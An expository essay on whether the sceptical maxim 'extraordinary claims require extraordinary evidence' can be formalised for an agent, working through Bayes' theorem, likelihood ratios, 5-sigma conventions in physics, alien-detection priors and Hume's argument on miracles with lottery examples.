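# Can "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" be stated precisely enough to program into an agent?

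## What does the maxim say, and what would it take to program it?

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a maxim of scientific scepticism. It means that the stranger a claim is, the stronger the evidence for it must be before a reasonable person accepts it. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the sentence famous in the late 1970s, in discussions of subjects such as levitation and alien visitors, and scientists now quote it in many other disputes. The maxim is hard to apply because two people who both accept it can disagree completely about which claims are extraordinary. That may do little harm in conversation, but it is a serious obstacle to building an agent, meaning here a program that forms beliefs from evidence and chooses actions based on them. A programmer has to replace the word "extraordinary" with something a machine can calculate, and the question is whether anyone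 can do that without losing what made the maxim sensible.

### From Hume to Sagan

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the idea its classic statement in 1748, in "Of Miracles", an essay on whether testimony could ever establish a miracle. He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and that testimony loses force as the reported fact becomes more unusual. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote early in the 19th century that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs the support of "strong proofs". The English wording usually quoted comes from a 1902 translation (O'Toole, 2015, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*). Thomas Jefferson applied the same thought in 1808 to reports of stones falling from the sky, which turned out to be true.

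The modern wording comes from Marcello Truzzi and Carl Sagan. Truzzi, a sociologist and the founding editor of the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*, wrote in a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", and later said he had based the popular phrase on Hume and Laplace. A contributor to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found no use of the version with "evidence" earlier than Sagan's in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan repeated it in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and the television series *Cosmos* (1980). Most accounts say that Sagan popularised the saying and was paraphrasing Truzzi. *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Loxton, 2012) calls this roughly true.

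Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that nobody can meet Truzzi's demand for proof of any claim, because an empirical science never proves anything in the logical sense. Sagan replaced "proof" with "evidence", which comes in amounts, so if either version of the maxim can be programmed, it is Sagan's.

Sagan defined neither "extraordinary claim" nor "extraordinary evidence". Truzzi wrote that something is extraordinary when it is unexpected, but he conceded that how much a strange event surprises us depends on our experience and background. Laplace was more exact, calling an event extraordinary if it belonged to a class with very few members, such as drawing the one black ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 white ones. Deming replies that a mathematician knows what is in the urn, whereas a scientist never has complete data, so calling an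 observation extraordinary can amount to assuming what needs to be shown.

The maxim's vagueness has made it hard to apply in scientific disputes. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cold period, citing iridium, glass spherules and signs of wildfire in sediments of the right age. A year later Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman called this an extraordinary claim in need of extraordinary evidence. Neither side could use the maxim to work out how much evidence would be enough. Deming also cites a 2011 paper by the psychologist Patrizio Tressoldi, who called the maxim central to the scientific method but admitted in the same paragraph that measures of "extraordinary evidence" rest entirely on subjective evaluation.

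Just before the maxim in *Broca's Brain*, Sagan wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", with the burden of proof on those who make the proposals, so he did not offer it as grounds for dismissing claims. The passage gives advice about what to investigate as well as a standard for what to believe, and a claim can be worth investigating without yet meeting the standard for belief.

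### The challenge on LessWrong

The demand for a programmable version arose around the end of 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Louie Helm had posted a fundraising appeal there for the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about the dangers of machines smarter than people. In the comments he clashed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was sceptical of arguments that rest on small chances of enormous benefits. Karnofsky answered that his position was much closer to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" than to simply disregarding such claims, and that he had told the institute how it could produce the evidence he wanted.

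That exchange prompted a user called XiXiDu to write a post, *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* XiXiDu was uneasy about where the best formal theories of reasoning lead when people follow them literally. The leading example was Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for five dollars and says that an astronomically large number of lives depends on the answer. The story is almost certainly false, but if the number is large enough, multiplying the lives by the tiny probability can still favour paying. XiXiDu's best guess was that people have to "draw a lot of arbitrary lines" and refuse to cross them.

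One commenter saw nothing wrong with the maxim, and did not see why a machine sceptical of Pascal's wager (the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies religious belief) would be harder to build than one sceptical of any other unsupported offer. A second commenter replied, "Please formulate that maxim precisely enough to program into an AI", and asked that the formulation solve the problem. This commenter said the best formulation available was Bayesian reasoning with something like Solomonoff's prior, which gives a hypothesis a higher probability the shorter the computer program that expresses it, but that this did not solve the problem. The first commenter answered that deciding how much effort to spend investigating a claim goes beyond prediction and belongs to decision theory, the theory of rational choice. The commenter could not supply source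 code, "or else we would be done", but thought an agent could perhaps learn to make such decisions from reward and loss.

The two never agreed on where the fault lay. One held that Solomonoff's method itself fails against the mugger. The other held that the method would correctly give the mugger's story a tiny probability, and that any trouble starts when somebody multiplies that probability by a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The first replied that the probability is tiny, "just not tiny enough". Both points can be true. A rule for assigning probabilities may be reasonable for prediction and still lead to absurd behaviour when combined with a particular rule for choosing actions, so a programmer has to specify both rules.

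Elsewhere in the same thread, somebody asked XiXiDu whether an "extraordinary claim" was one that strikes us as absurd or one that conflicts with many things we already believe. XiXiDu chose neither, and answered that a claim becomes extraordinary when acting on its implications would mean running inappropriately high risks, given the evidence. The questioner then asked whether a passenger's shout that there is a deer in the road is an extraordinary claim, since swerving is a large risk for the driver. Surely it is not, and the driver should probably act on it at once. XiXiDu had also suggested using intuition to judge whether evidence is insufficient, and reducing the promised utility accordingly. Another participant pointed out that nobody can apply this sort of advice without first knowing the adviser's intuitions, and a programmer would have the same problem.

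### Probability, odds and bits

Another comment in the thread gives an everyday example. The commenter puts the chance that a friend, Sam, is roasting a turkey below 1%. Then Sam phones, says he is roasting a turkey and invites the commenter to dinner. The commenter now puts the chance above 90%. The first figure is the claim's *prior probability*, its probability before taking the evidence into account, and the second is its *posterior probability*, its probability afterwards.

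The step from one to the other is easiest to follow in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. How far the call should move them depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that Sam would make such a call on half of the evenings when he roasts a turkey, and on one in 2,000 of the evenings when he does not, as a joke or because he has mistaken a large chicken for one. The ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, has a simple form in these terms:

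posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim and E for the evidence, and with P(E | H) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

For Sam's turkey, 1/99 times 1,000 gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

Evidence that doubles the odds is one *bit* of evidence. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so Sam's call carries about ten bits, which is a lot for a conversation about dinner. Bits are convenient because we can add them instead of multiplying ratios. A claim with a prior of one in a million needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, and evidence as strong as Sam's call would raise it only to about one in a thousand.

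To decide whether to go to dinner, an agent also needs *expected utility*, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome of an act times its probability. Suppose a turkey dinner is worth 10 units, a wasted journey is worth −5 and staying at home is worth 0. At a 91% probability of dinner, going has an expected utility of 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 5, or about 8.7, so the commenter should go. The break-even probability is one third, so between one third and one half the commenter should go even though the dinner is probably not happening.

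### What a program would need

Trying to program the maxim tests whether we understand it. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an explanatory dialogue, argues for this kind of test by comparing two men who wrote about chess-playing machines. Edgar Allan Poe, in the 1830s, was confused about the problem in a way that Claude Shannon, in 1950, was not. Someone who can state code that would solve a problem on a computer with unlimited power at least understands the task, even if no real computer could run the code, and someone who can't is still confused about it. To state such code for the maxim, a programmer would have to supply five things.

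1. A representation of the claim. An English sentence has no probability until the agent has translated it into a set of possible worlds in which it is true. That is easy for Sam's turkey and much less so for a stranger who claims powers from outside the known universe. The worlds to which an agent gives more than zero probability make up its *hypothesis class*, and a claim that is true in none of them starts with odds of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

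2. A number for how extraordinary the claim is. The obvious candidate is the prior probability, but Bayes' theorem takes the prior as an input and has nothing to offer on where it comes from. XiXiDu made this complaint in the thread: people fill in the variables by intuition, and the mathematics then gives them more confidence in the result than they have earned. A program needs a stated procedure for producing the number. Hume, with his appeal to past experience, and Laplace, with his small classes, point towards different procedures.

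3. A number for the strength of the evidence. If this is the likelihood ratio, the harder half of it is the probability of the evidence when the claim is false. Estimating that takes an *error model*, an explicit account of how the report could arise anyway, through mistake, fraud or chance. The result can be very sensitive to it. If Sam is a joker who invents a turkey on one evening in 50, his call has a likelihood ratio of only 25, and the probability of turkey rises to about 20% where it was 91% before.

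4. A threshold for belief or action. The word "require" in the maxim implies that some amount of evidence is enough, and leaves open what it is enough for. A scientist might want a posterior probability of 99% before calling a claim established. For a decision the threshold depends on what is at stake, as it did with the dinner, and this creates a difficulty of its own. If the dinner were worth 10 billion units instead of 10, the break-even probability would fall from one third to about one in two billion. Anyone who can name the stakes can then push the threshold as low as they like.

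5. A computation that finishes. Solomonoff's prior is the best-known attempt to produce the second number by a fixed procedure, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists two well-known problems with it: it depends on which universal Turing machine (roughly, which programming language) one chooses for measuring the length of programs, and it is not computable. No program, however long it runs, is guaranteed to work out the exact values. An agent in the world has to answer the stranger before he walks away, so it would need some approximation. By Arbital's standard, a version of the maxim that met every requirement except this one would still be a real advance, since what remained would be a problem of computing and no longer a confusion about what "extraordinary" means.

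## Is the maxim just Bayes' theorem?

Many people who quote the maxim would say yes. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a post on the Secular Frontier blog, gives the standard reading. An extraordinary claim is a hypothesis that is extremely improbable on background information alone. Evidence is extraordinary when the hypothesis predicts it so much better than the rival hypotheses do that the difference makes up for that improbability. So the claim has a very low prior and the evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. The odds form of the theorem then tells us how high the ratio has to be. A claim becomes more probable than not when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against it:

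P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) > P(not-H) / P(H)

The odds against Sam's turkey were 99 to 1, so any ratio above 99 would have been enough, and his phone call supplied 1,000.

### A one-in-a-million claim

Suppose again that a claim has a prior of one in a million, and that it is certain to pass a test if true but has a 1% chance of passing if false. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 100, or about 6.6 bits. If several such tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't change a false claim's chance of passing the next, their ratios multiply.

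| Tests passed | Bits of evidence | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 6.6 | about 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 13.3 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 19.9 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 26.6 | about 100 to 1 | 99% |

The first pass leaves the claim's probability at one in 10,000, and someone who treated the maxim as a threshold might call this insufficient and discard the result. If they did the same after every test, no number of such tests could persuade them. An agent that follows Bayes' theorem also disbelieves the claim after one pass, but it keeps the 6.6 bits of evidence and believes the claim after three more passes.

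Extraordinary evidence gets nearly all its strength from being very unlikely if the claim is false. Suppose the evidence would appear half the time if the claim were true. For a likelihood ratio of a million, it must appear only once in two million times if the claim is false. Raising the first probability from 50% to certainty would only double the ratio, which adds one bit of evidence. A claim that perfectly explains an observation therefore gains very little support from it if the observation was likely anyway.

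### Why strong evidence for a false claim is rare

We can put a limit on how often a false claim gets strong support. Write K(e) for the likelihood ratio of a possible outcome e, and consider all the outcomes for which K(e) is at least some number k. Each of them is, by definition, at least k times less probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Adding them up gives:

P(K ≥ k | not-H) = Σ P(e | not-H) ≤ (1/k) × Σ P(e | H) ≤ 1/k

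The last step holds because the probabilities of different outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. So if a claim is false, the probability of getting evidence that favours it by a ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. For example, evidence favouring a false claim by a million to one should turn up, on average, no more than once in a million tries.

The limit holds even if the investigator checks the evidence as it arrives and stops when it most favors the hypothesis. For example, an investigator might toss a fair coin up to 300 times, updating after each toss the likelihood ratio for the false hypothesis that it lands heads three times in four against the true hypothesis that it is fair. The ratio reaches 10 at some point in about 8% of runs, 100 in about 0.8% and 1,000 in about 0.08%.

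This is a good reason for an agent to use the theorem. If it examines a million false claims and demands a likelihood ratio of a million before accepting any of them, it should expect to be fooled at most about once. But this holds only if the agent has the right value for P(E | not-H). If it thinks a laboratory produces a false positive once in a million experiments, and the true figure is once in a thousand, "million to one" results will fool it a thousand times more often than it expects.

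### Strong evidence in everyday life

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence Is Common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people often encounter strong evidence. When someone once asked his name, he answered "Mark Xu". He puts the prior odds that a given person has that name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he considers generous. After hearing his answer, the other person would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. Moving between those odds takes a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits of evidence, which Xu supplied by saying two words. His other examples include looking up a country's capital on Wikipedia and hearing someone say that they can juggle.

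This is consistent with the 1/k limit. Everyone gives some name when asked, but a person who is not called Mark Xu will almost never give that one. Extraordinary evidence therefore doesn't have to be strange or come from special apparatus, and sometimes the answer to a simple question is enough.

In reply to the post, Duncan Sabien objected that saying a name does not provide 24 bits and that the precise figure would intimidate less mathematical readers. Guy Srinivasan suspected that the example tacitly assumes a world of good faith, when the chance of a lie is what matters. They have a point, because Xu never estimates how often people give false names. He guesses the posterior from a bet, guesses the prior, and works out the ratio that must connect them. This is a fair way to show how far our beliefs move in ordinary conversation, but a program has no bet to start from and needs the ratio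 to calculate the posterior.

Marcello Herreshoff put a more exact limit on the argument. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a randomly chosen victim's licence, then no amount of checking licences can make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. Evidence can often easily raise a one-in-a-million possibility to the point where it deserves attention, but getting from there to near certainty is much harder.

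Xu's other kind of example shows how easily the ratio can be misjudged. He says that a trader needs evidence of only 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being in the top 1% (99 to 1 would be enough), and that this might be easy to get. One reader had suggested that a year of excellent returns would be strong evidence. Satvik Beri, a data scientist, replied that markets stay in the same regime for long periods, so a strategy that did well for a year is quite likely to be average the next. A year of daily profits may therefore reflect one piece of luck rather than hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

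It also seems unsatisfying to call "my name is Mark Xu" an extraordinary claim. Its prior is as low as that of many claims that sceptics ridicule, but nobody ridicules it. Any particular lottery result raises the same difficulty. These cases suggest that we mean more by "extraordinary" than having a low prior.

### Putting numbers on the maxim in particle physics

Particle physics is a good place to look for a numerical version of the maxim because it already has a numerical standard for discovery. Physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma" (5σ), or five standard deviations from what known processes would produce. The probability that known processes alone would give a deviation at least that large, called the result's *p-value*, is about three in ten million. *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) asks whether the same standard should apply to every search.

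Lyons, a physicist at Imperial College London and Oxford, gives four reasons for the 5σ convention. Many 3σ and 4σ effects have disappeared when more data came in. An experiment that looks in many places is likely to find a fluctuation somewhere (the look-elsewhere effect). Systematic errors, such as a miscalibrated detector, are hard to estimate. If the systematic error dominates and its estimate is half what it should be, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and the correct p-value is 20,000 times larger. The fourth reason is what he calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor". Physicists would want extremely strong data before accepting that colliding protons do not conserve energy, because they give that idea a very low prior. In discussing this reason, Lyons writes out Bayes' theorem and says there is sense in the maxim.

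These reasons are stronger for some searches than for others, so Lyons proposes a graded scale. Some of his suggestions are below. The last column converts each level into the chance of a fluctuation at least that large.

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors | Suggested level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quark | No | Low | No | No | 3σ | 1 in 740 |
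| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Unknown mass | Medium | 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Higgs with a spin other than zero | Yes | High | No | Medium | 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Supersymmetry | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7σ | 1 in 780 billion |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7σ | 1 in 780 billion |
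| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | Above 8σ | Under 1 in 1,600 trillion |

The top and bottom rows fit the maxim well. Theory predicted single top quarks, so not finding them would have been surprising. Faster-than-light neutrinos would have cast doubt on the principle that causes precede their effects, so when an experiment seemed to detect them, an undiscovered error was the more likely explanation.

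The rows in between follow a less clear pattern. Gravitational waves get 7σ, although finding them would surprise nobody. The threshold is high because they could arrive at any time and in many forms, so there are many ways for noise to resemble them by chance. The muon anomaly and the Higgs with the wrong spin have the same entries for surprise, impact and look-elsewhere effect, but the muon anomaly gets the lower threshold even though its systematic errors are a worse problem. So a programmer could not recover Lyons's thresholds from the other columns of his table. He did not offer them as a formula, and says they are meant to provoke discussion and are not rigid rules.

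Unlike the other factors, impact has no place in Bayes' theorem, because how much a discovery would matter doesn't affect how probable it is. Impact may well be a reason to be careful before announcing something, since a false announcement does more harm when the subject is important, but then the threshold depends on the harm an error would do as well as on belief.

A number of sigmas also does not measure evidence in the theorem's sense, because it expresses a p-value, which depends on how badly the data fit known physics but not on how well they fit the new claim. In an example from Lyons, known physics predicts 1 event and the new theory predicts 10. If the experiment records 10, the result is 5.2σ and the likelihood ratio favours the new theory by about 1.2 million to 1. If the experiment runs ten times longer, the predictions become 10 and 100. Recording 31 events is then a 5.3σ result,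 but 31 is so far short of 100 that the likelihood ratio favours known physics by 120 million to 1. The evidence is about 20 bits for the new theory in the first case and 27 bits against it in the second, but an agent that used 5σ as its definition of extraordinary evidence would announce a discovery both times.

In *Extraordinary claims*, Dorigo (2015), another critic in the field, calls the convention an ad-hoc recipe with no solid foundations. A decade after his table, Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, still hoped for a more nuanced approach. His new examples included a measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, which disagreed with theory by 7σ and with a later measurement by another experiment. He suggested reporting the p-value along with the degree of surprise, the look-elsewhere effect and the main source of error, and he thought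 a group of respected physicists, such as the directors of large laboratories, might have to decide what counts as a discovery. This may be sensible for physics, but it relies on the human judgement that a programmer was hoping to remove.

### How the prior sets the price of evidence

The search for alien life has no agreed standard, so Kipping and Wright (2023) derived one from Bayes' theorem in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*. They imagine a survey of planets or other targets and compare two hypotheses. The first is that life exists on some unknown fraction of the targets, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally probable before the survey. The second is that it exists on none. They assume an ideal instrument that never misses life and never raises a false alarm.

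Suppose the survey checks N planets and finds nothing. If there is no life, this was certain to happen. If there is life on a fraction f, the probability was (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, and the average of that over all values of f is 1/(N + 1). So N empty planets give a likelihood ratio of N + 1 against life. An "agnostic" experimenter, one who starts at even odds and wants odds of 10 to 1, needs nine empty planets. For an experimenter with other priors the requirement is:

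N ≥ (prior odds in favour of life) × 10 − 1

Someone who began 100 to 1 in favour of life would need 999 empty planets, and someone who began at a million to one would need almost ten million. The maxim works in both directions, since the claim that the planets are empty is extraordinary to a firm believer in aliens. Kipping and Wright call an experimenter "dogmatic" if the prior odds are infinite or zero. No amount of data from a realistic experiment could overturn such a prior, so they advise dogmatic experimenters not to waste time on experiments.

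The calculation also shows that the number of observations an agent needs is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. In the worked example, three tests overcame odds of a million to one. Here, overcoming the same odds takes about a million empty planets, because each new one adds so little to the evidence from those before it. A single detection by the ideal instrument would be conclusive, since it could not happen if there were no life.

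Even a perfect instrument would leave some uncertainty. Suppose the data rule out every known natural process. The cause might then be aliens or a natural process that nobody has discovered yet, and the data do not favour either. If u is the probability of an undiscovered natural process at that point, the odds on aliens can never exceed (1 − u)/u. For the odds to exceed 10 to 1, u has to be below 1/11, or 9.09%. Kipping and Wright call this the Alien Hunter's Criterion. Oxygen in a distant planet's atmosphere once looked like a promising sign of life, but over the past decade or so researchers have found several ways for it to build up without life, and nobody knows how many more there are. "Not aliens" covers many hypotheses, and an agent has to give some probability to those it can't yet describe.

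### Deming's objection

One objection is that the prior is just an opinion. Deming complains that people call any idea extraordinary if it goes against majority opinion, and use the maxim to suppress innovation. He prefers Hume's definition, that a claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it. On that definition, extraordinary evidence is a very large number of ordinary observations supporting the claim. If people have watched lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations of floating lead to establish that it floats.

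A claim is not extraordinary under this definition merely because it is new. Stones have always fallen, but that was no evidence against aeroplanes, because stones don't have engines or wings. Deming says the same about cold fusion, the claimed production of nuclear energy at around room temperature. Earlier failures count against it only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical. If even one thing differed, a single success makes the evidence "one-to-zero" in favour.

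Counting would be easy to program, but this version of it does not work. No two experiments are identical in every respect, so anyone could discount any number of past failures by changing a detail. One report of success, however careless, would then be enough, because no failures would count against it. Deming's rule also gives every observation the same weight, although one well-controlled measurement can be stronger evidence than a thousand casual ones. The aeroplane example depends on a judgement about which past cases are relevant, and that judgement is part of what goes into a prior.

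People who use Bayes' theorem to learn from past observations can reach a conclusion quite unlike Hume's, even though the same theorem is supposed to make us sceptical. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) considers many testimonies to a common event and a single testimony to an uncommon one. It learns the frequencies of the uncommon event and of false testimony from the data, and assumes that witnesses are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Under these assumptions, the probability of the uncommon event is 0.5, because the long run of ordinary reports is equally good evidence that uncommon events are rare and that mistakes are rare, so neither is the better explanation of the odd report. The paper concludes that scientists should have been more open to Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, which he reported in 1984. I would not want an agent to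 treat every odd report this way, since we often know a good deal about how a particular kind of mistake arises.

The Bayesian reply to Deming concedes that "extraordinary" is subjective. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* takes probability to be a person's degree of belief given what that person knows, so what counts as extraordinary varies from person to person. A healing miracle attributed to the Virgin Mary is far more extraordinary to a naturalist than to a Catholic. The post proposes that both sides state the background information behind their priors, but admits that this won't settle the disagreement. Suppose the naturalist's prior is one in a billion, the Catholic's is one in 100, and both accept evidence that favors the miracle by 10,000 to 1. The naturalist then gives the miracle a probability of about one in 100,000, and the Catholic gives it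 about 99%.

Still, the reply addresses the misuse that bothers Deming most. A critic who calls the impact hypothesis extraordinary and gives it a prior of one in 1,000 has admitted that it would become probable given evidence more than 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The critic can no longer raise the standard each time new evidence arrives. But a programmer could give an agent either the naturalist's prior or the Catholic's, and the theorem provides no way to choose between them.

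### What the theorem settles and what it leaves open

Bayes' theorem doesn't completely settle any of the five things a programmer has to supply. It specifies exactly how to combine the prior and the likelihood ratio, but not how to represent the claim, where to get those numbers, or how high the posterior has to be.

Some statisticians have tried to do without an outside source for the prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) says that choosing a prior is hardest for "out of the blue" effects, with no relevant earlier evidence, and describes a 2018 proposal by Robert Matthews. His method works backwards from the finding to the sceptical prior that would be just strong enough to make it unconvincing. If the finding is so strong that it conflicts with that prior, it has "intrinsic credibility". One version of the rule supports lowering the usual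 p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. A program could apply this rule, but the standard comes from the finding's own numbers, so it would be the same for a new blood-pressure drug as for telepathy, and the maxim was supposed to treat those differently.

The likelihoods are no easier to specify. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) is about process tracing, a method social scientists use to work out what caused a particular event. In its running example, the same evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20.67 under equal weights and 2.73 in the worst case. The paper proposes reporting both figures and accepting a hypothesis only if the equal-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1.

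That 20 is a convention the paper takes from a 1995 article by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery. Kipping and Wright cite the same article for their "strong evidence" threshold of 10. A fixed threshold for the evidence alone also ignores the prior, which the maxim requires us to consider. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) warns that accepting a hypothesis whenever a test reaches the conventional 0.05 level is especially misleading when the prior odds are low. For example, a test that detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time has a ratio of 16, which raises the probability of a one-in-1,000 claim to only 1.6%.

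People may also want different thresholds for different purposes. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke, Crystal and colleagues, 2021), the psychologist Richard Shiffrin discussed a study reporting that honeybees can add and subtract. He argued that the maxim applies to accepting such a claim, not to publishing it for the first time. E.-J. Wagenmakers disagreed, because published claims are very hard to dislodge. He pointed to an attempt to repeat 31 studies from a leading psychology journal, in which 30 of the original results were statistically significant but only 6 of the repeats were.

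Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, proves how little Bayes' theorem constrains an agent when all these choices are open. He considers a juror who starts with a 50% probability of guilt, updates by Bayes' theorem and convicts when the probability reaches a fixed threshold above 50%. Some set of probabilities makes any pattern of verdicts consistent with the theorem, provided that the juror acquits after hearing no testimony and convicts after some possible testimony. The proof sets the probability of guilt equal to the threshold after any testimony that leads to conviction and correspondingly low after any other, then weights the cases so that the average is 50%. One of the jurors this allows convicts whenever at least two witnesses have testified, whatever they said. A programmer could likewise build an agent that believed in alien visitors whenever at least two witnesses had testified,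 without violating Bayes' theorem.

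## What makes a claim extraordinary, if not low probability alone?

Any particular lottery result is very improbable before the draw, yet people believe it when they read it in the newspaper. If a low prior probability were enough to make a claim extraordinary, we ought to doubt every winning number as we would doubt a miracle. Richard Price, the minister and philosopher who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763, raised this objection against Hume a few years later, and Christian apologists such as William Lane Craig still raise it.

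### The newspaper and the friend

Suppose that a lottery has ten million tickets and a newspaper reports that number 4,711,302 has won. The prior is one in ten million. Suppose also that the newspaper misprints the winning number 1% of the time. It is tempting to compare these two figures and conclude that a misprint is far more likely than the reported result. But 1% is the chance of some misprint, and the theorem asks for the chance of this one. A misprint could have produced any of 9,999,999 wrong numbers. If they are all equally likely, then:

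P(report | 4,711,302 won) = 0.99

P(report | another number won) = 0.01 / 9,999,999, or about one in a billion

The likelihood ratio is about 990 million, or 30 bits. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 9,999,999 gives posterior odds of 99 to 1, so the report is 99% likely to be right. The size of the lottery doesn't change this probability, because with a billion tickets the prior would be 100 times lower, but so would the chance of printing that number by mistake.

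Suppose a friend with one ticket says, "I won." The prior is again one in ten million. Assume that a winner would certainly say so, and that one non-winner in a thousand would also say so, as a joke or after misreading the ticket. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the posterior is about one in ten thousand. The friend's claim is almost certainly false and the newspaper's is almost certainly true, although they started from the same prior. The difference comes from the error model, because the newspaper's mistakes are spread over millions of numbers, while the friend's mistakes and jokes all produce the same sentence.

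The same newspaper can produce both results. Suppose one misprint in ten happens because somebody forgets to replace last week's number. If the paper then reports last week's number as this week's winner, the chance of seeing that report by mistake is one in 1,000, and the posterior probability that the report is true falls to about one in 10,000. A reader would be right to find the report suspicious, even though last week's number was as likely to win as any other.

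*Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), by the philosopher of science John Earman, is the best-known modern attack on Hume's essay. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* credits Earman with the same point about a witness who testifies that John Doe won the lottery. To judge the testimony, we need to know how often witnesses are wrong (here, 10% of the time) and how likely a mistaken witness would be to name John Doe.

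### Is Hume's maxim more than a truism?

Hume defined a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". We believe in a law because experience has always agreed with it, so the same experience counts against any report of an exception. Experience can also support the report, because it shows us how reliable different kinds of witness are. According to *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2025), Hume allows no standard for judging testimony except its conformity to experience, even when the miracle is supposed to be divine. If the testimony is so good that it would amount to a proof on its own, there is "proof against proof". The stronger proof then prevails, but the weaker one reduces its force.

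Hume drew from this the general maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". He did not write in symbols, and philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities he was comparing. Here M is the miracle, t is the testimony that it happened, and a miracle counts as established if P(M | t) is above one half.

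Earman takes both probabilities to be conditional on the testimony, so in Nygaard's summary the maxim compares P(not-M | t) with P(M | t). On this reading, we should believe the miracle only if it is more likely than not, given the testimony. Earman calls this trivial, and on his reading it is. Hume added that the stronger side gives us only as much assurance as remains after we deduct the weaker side. *Hume, miracles, and probabilities*, Peter Millican's answer to Earman, reports that Earman finds this second part nonsensical. Both probabilities already account for all the evidence, so a further deduction would count the opposing evidence twice.

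Millican's slides for that answer set out two other readings. Earman thinks Price took the maxim to mean that P(M) must be greater than P(not-M | t), the probability that the report is false now that we have heard it. The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel, Donald Gillies and Colin Howson instead compare P(M) with P(not-M and t), the probability, before anyone has testified, that the miracle will not happen and the witness will say that it did. Gillies had earlier published a Bayesian analysis of Hume's argument with the statistician Philip Dawid in 1989.

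Millican's own reading turns on the words "of such a kind", which Hume used of the testimony. *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles* (1993) distinguishes a "token" reading, which is about the falsehood of this particular report, from a "type" reading, which is about testimony of this kind in general. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles*, says that Hume seems to assume that each kind of testimony has its own typical rate of falsehood, which we can judge without considering what the witness reports. Call that rate f. If a witness of this kind is wrong with probability f whether or not the miracle happened, then the testimony makes the miracle more likely than not when:

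P(M) × (1 − f) > [1 − P(M)] × f

The term P(M) × f appears on both sides and cancels, leaving P(M) > f. The miracle must therefore be less improbable than a falsehood from that kind of witness, which is very close to what Hume wrote.

The lottery is a good test of all four readings. For the friend, f is the one in 1,000 from the error model.

| Condition for belief | Newspaper | Friend |
|---|---|---|
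| P(M) > P(not-M given t) | 1 in 10 million against 1 in 100: fails | 1 in 10 million against nearly 1: fails |
| P(M) > P(not-M and t) | 1 in 10 million against 1 in a billion: passes | 1 in 10 million against 1 in 1,000: fails |
| P(M given t) > P(not-M given t) | 99% against 1%: passes | 0.01% against 99.99%: fails |
| P(M) > f | 1 in 10 million against 1 in 100: fails | 1 in 10 million against 1 in 1,000: fails |

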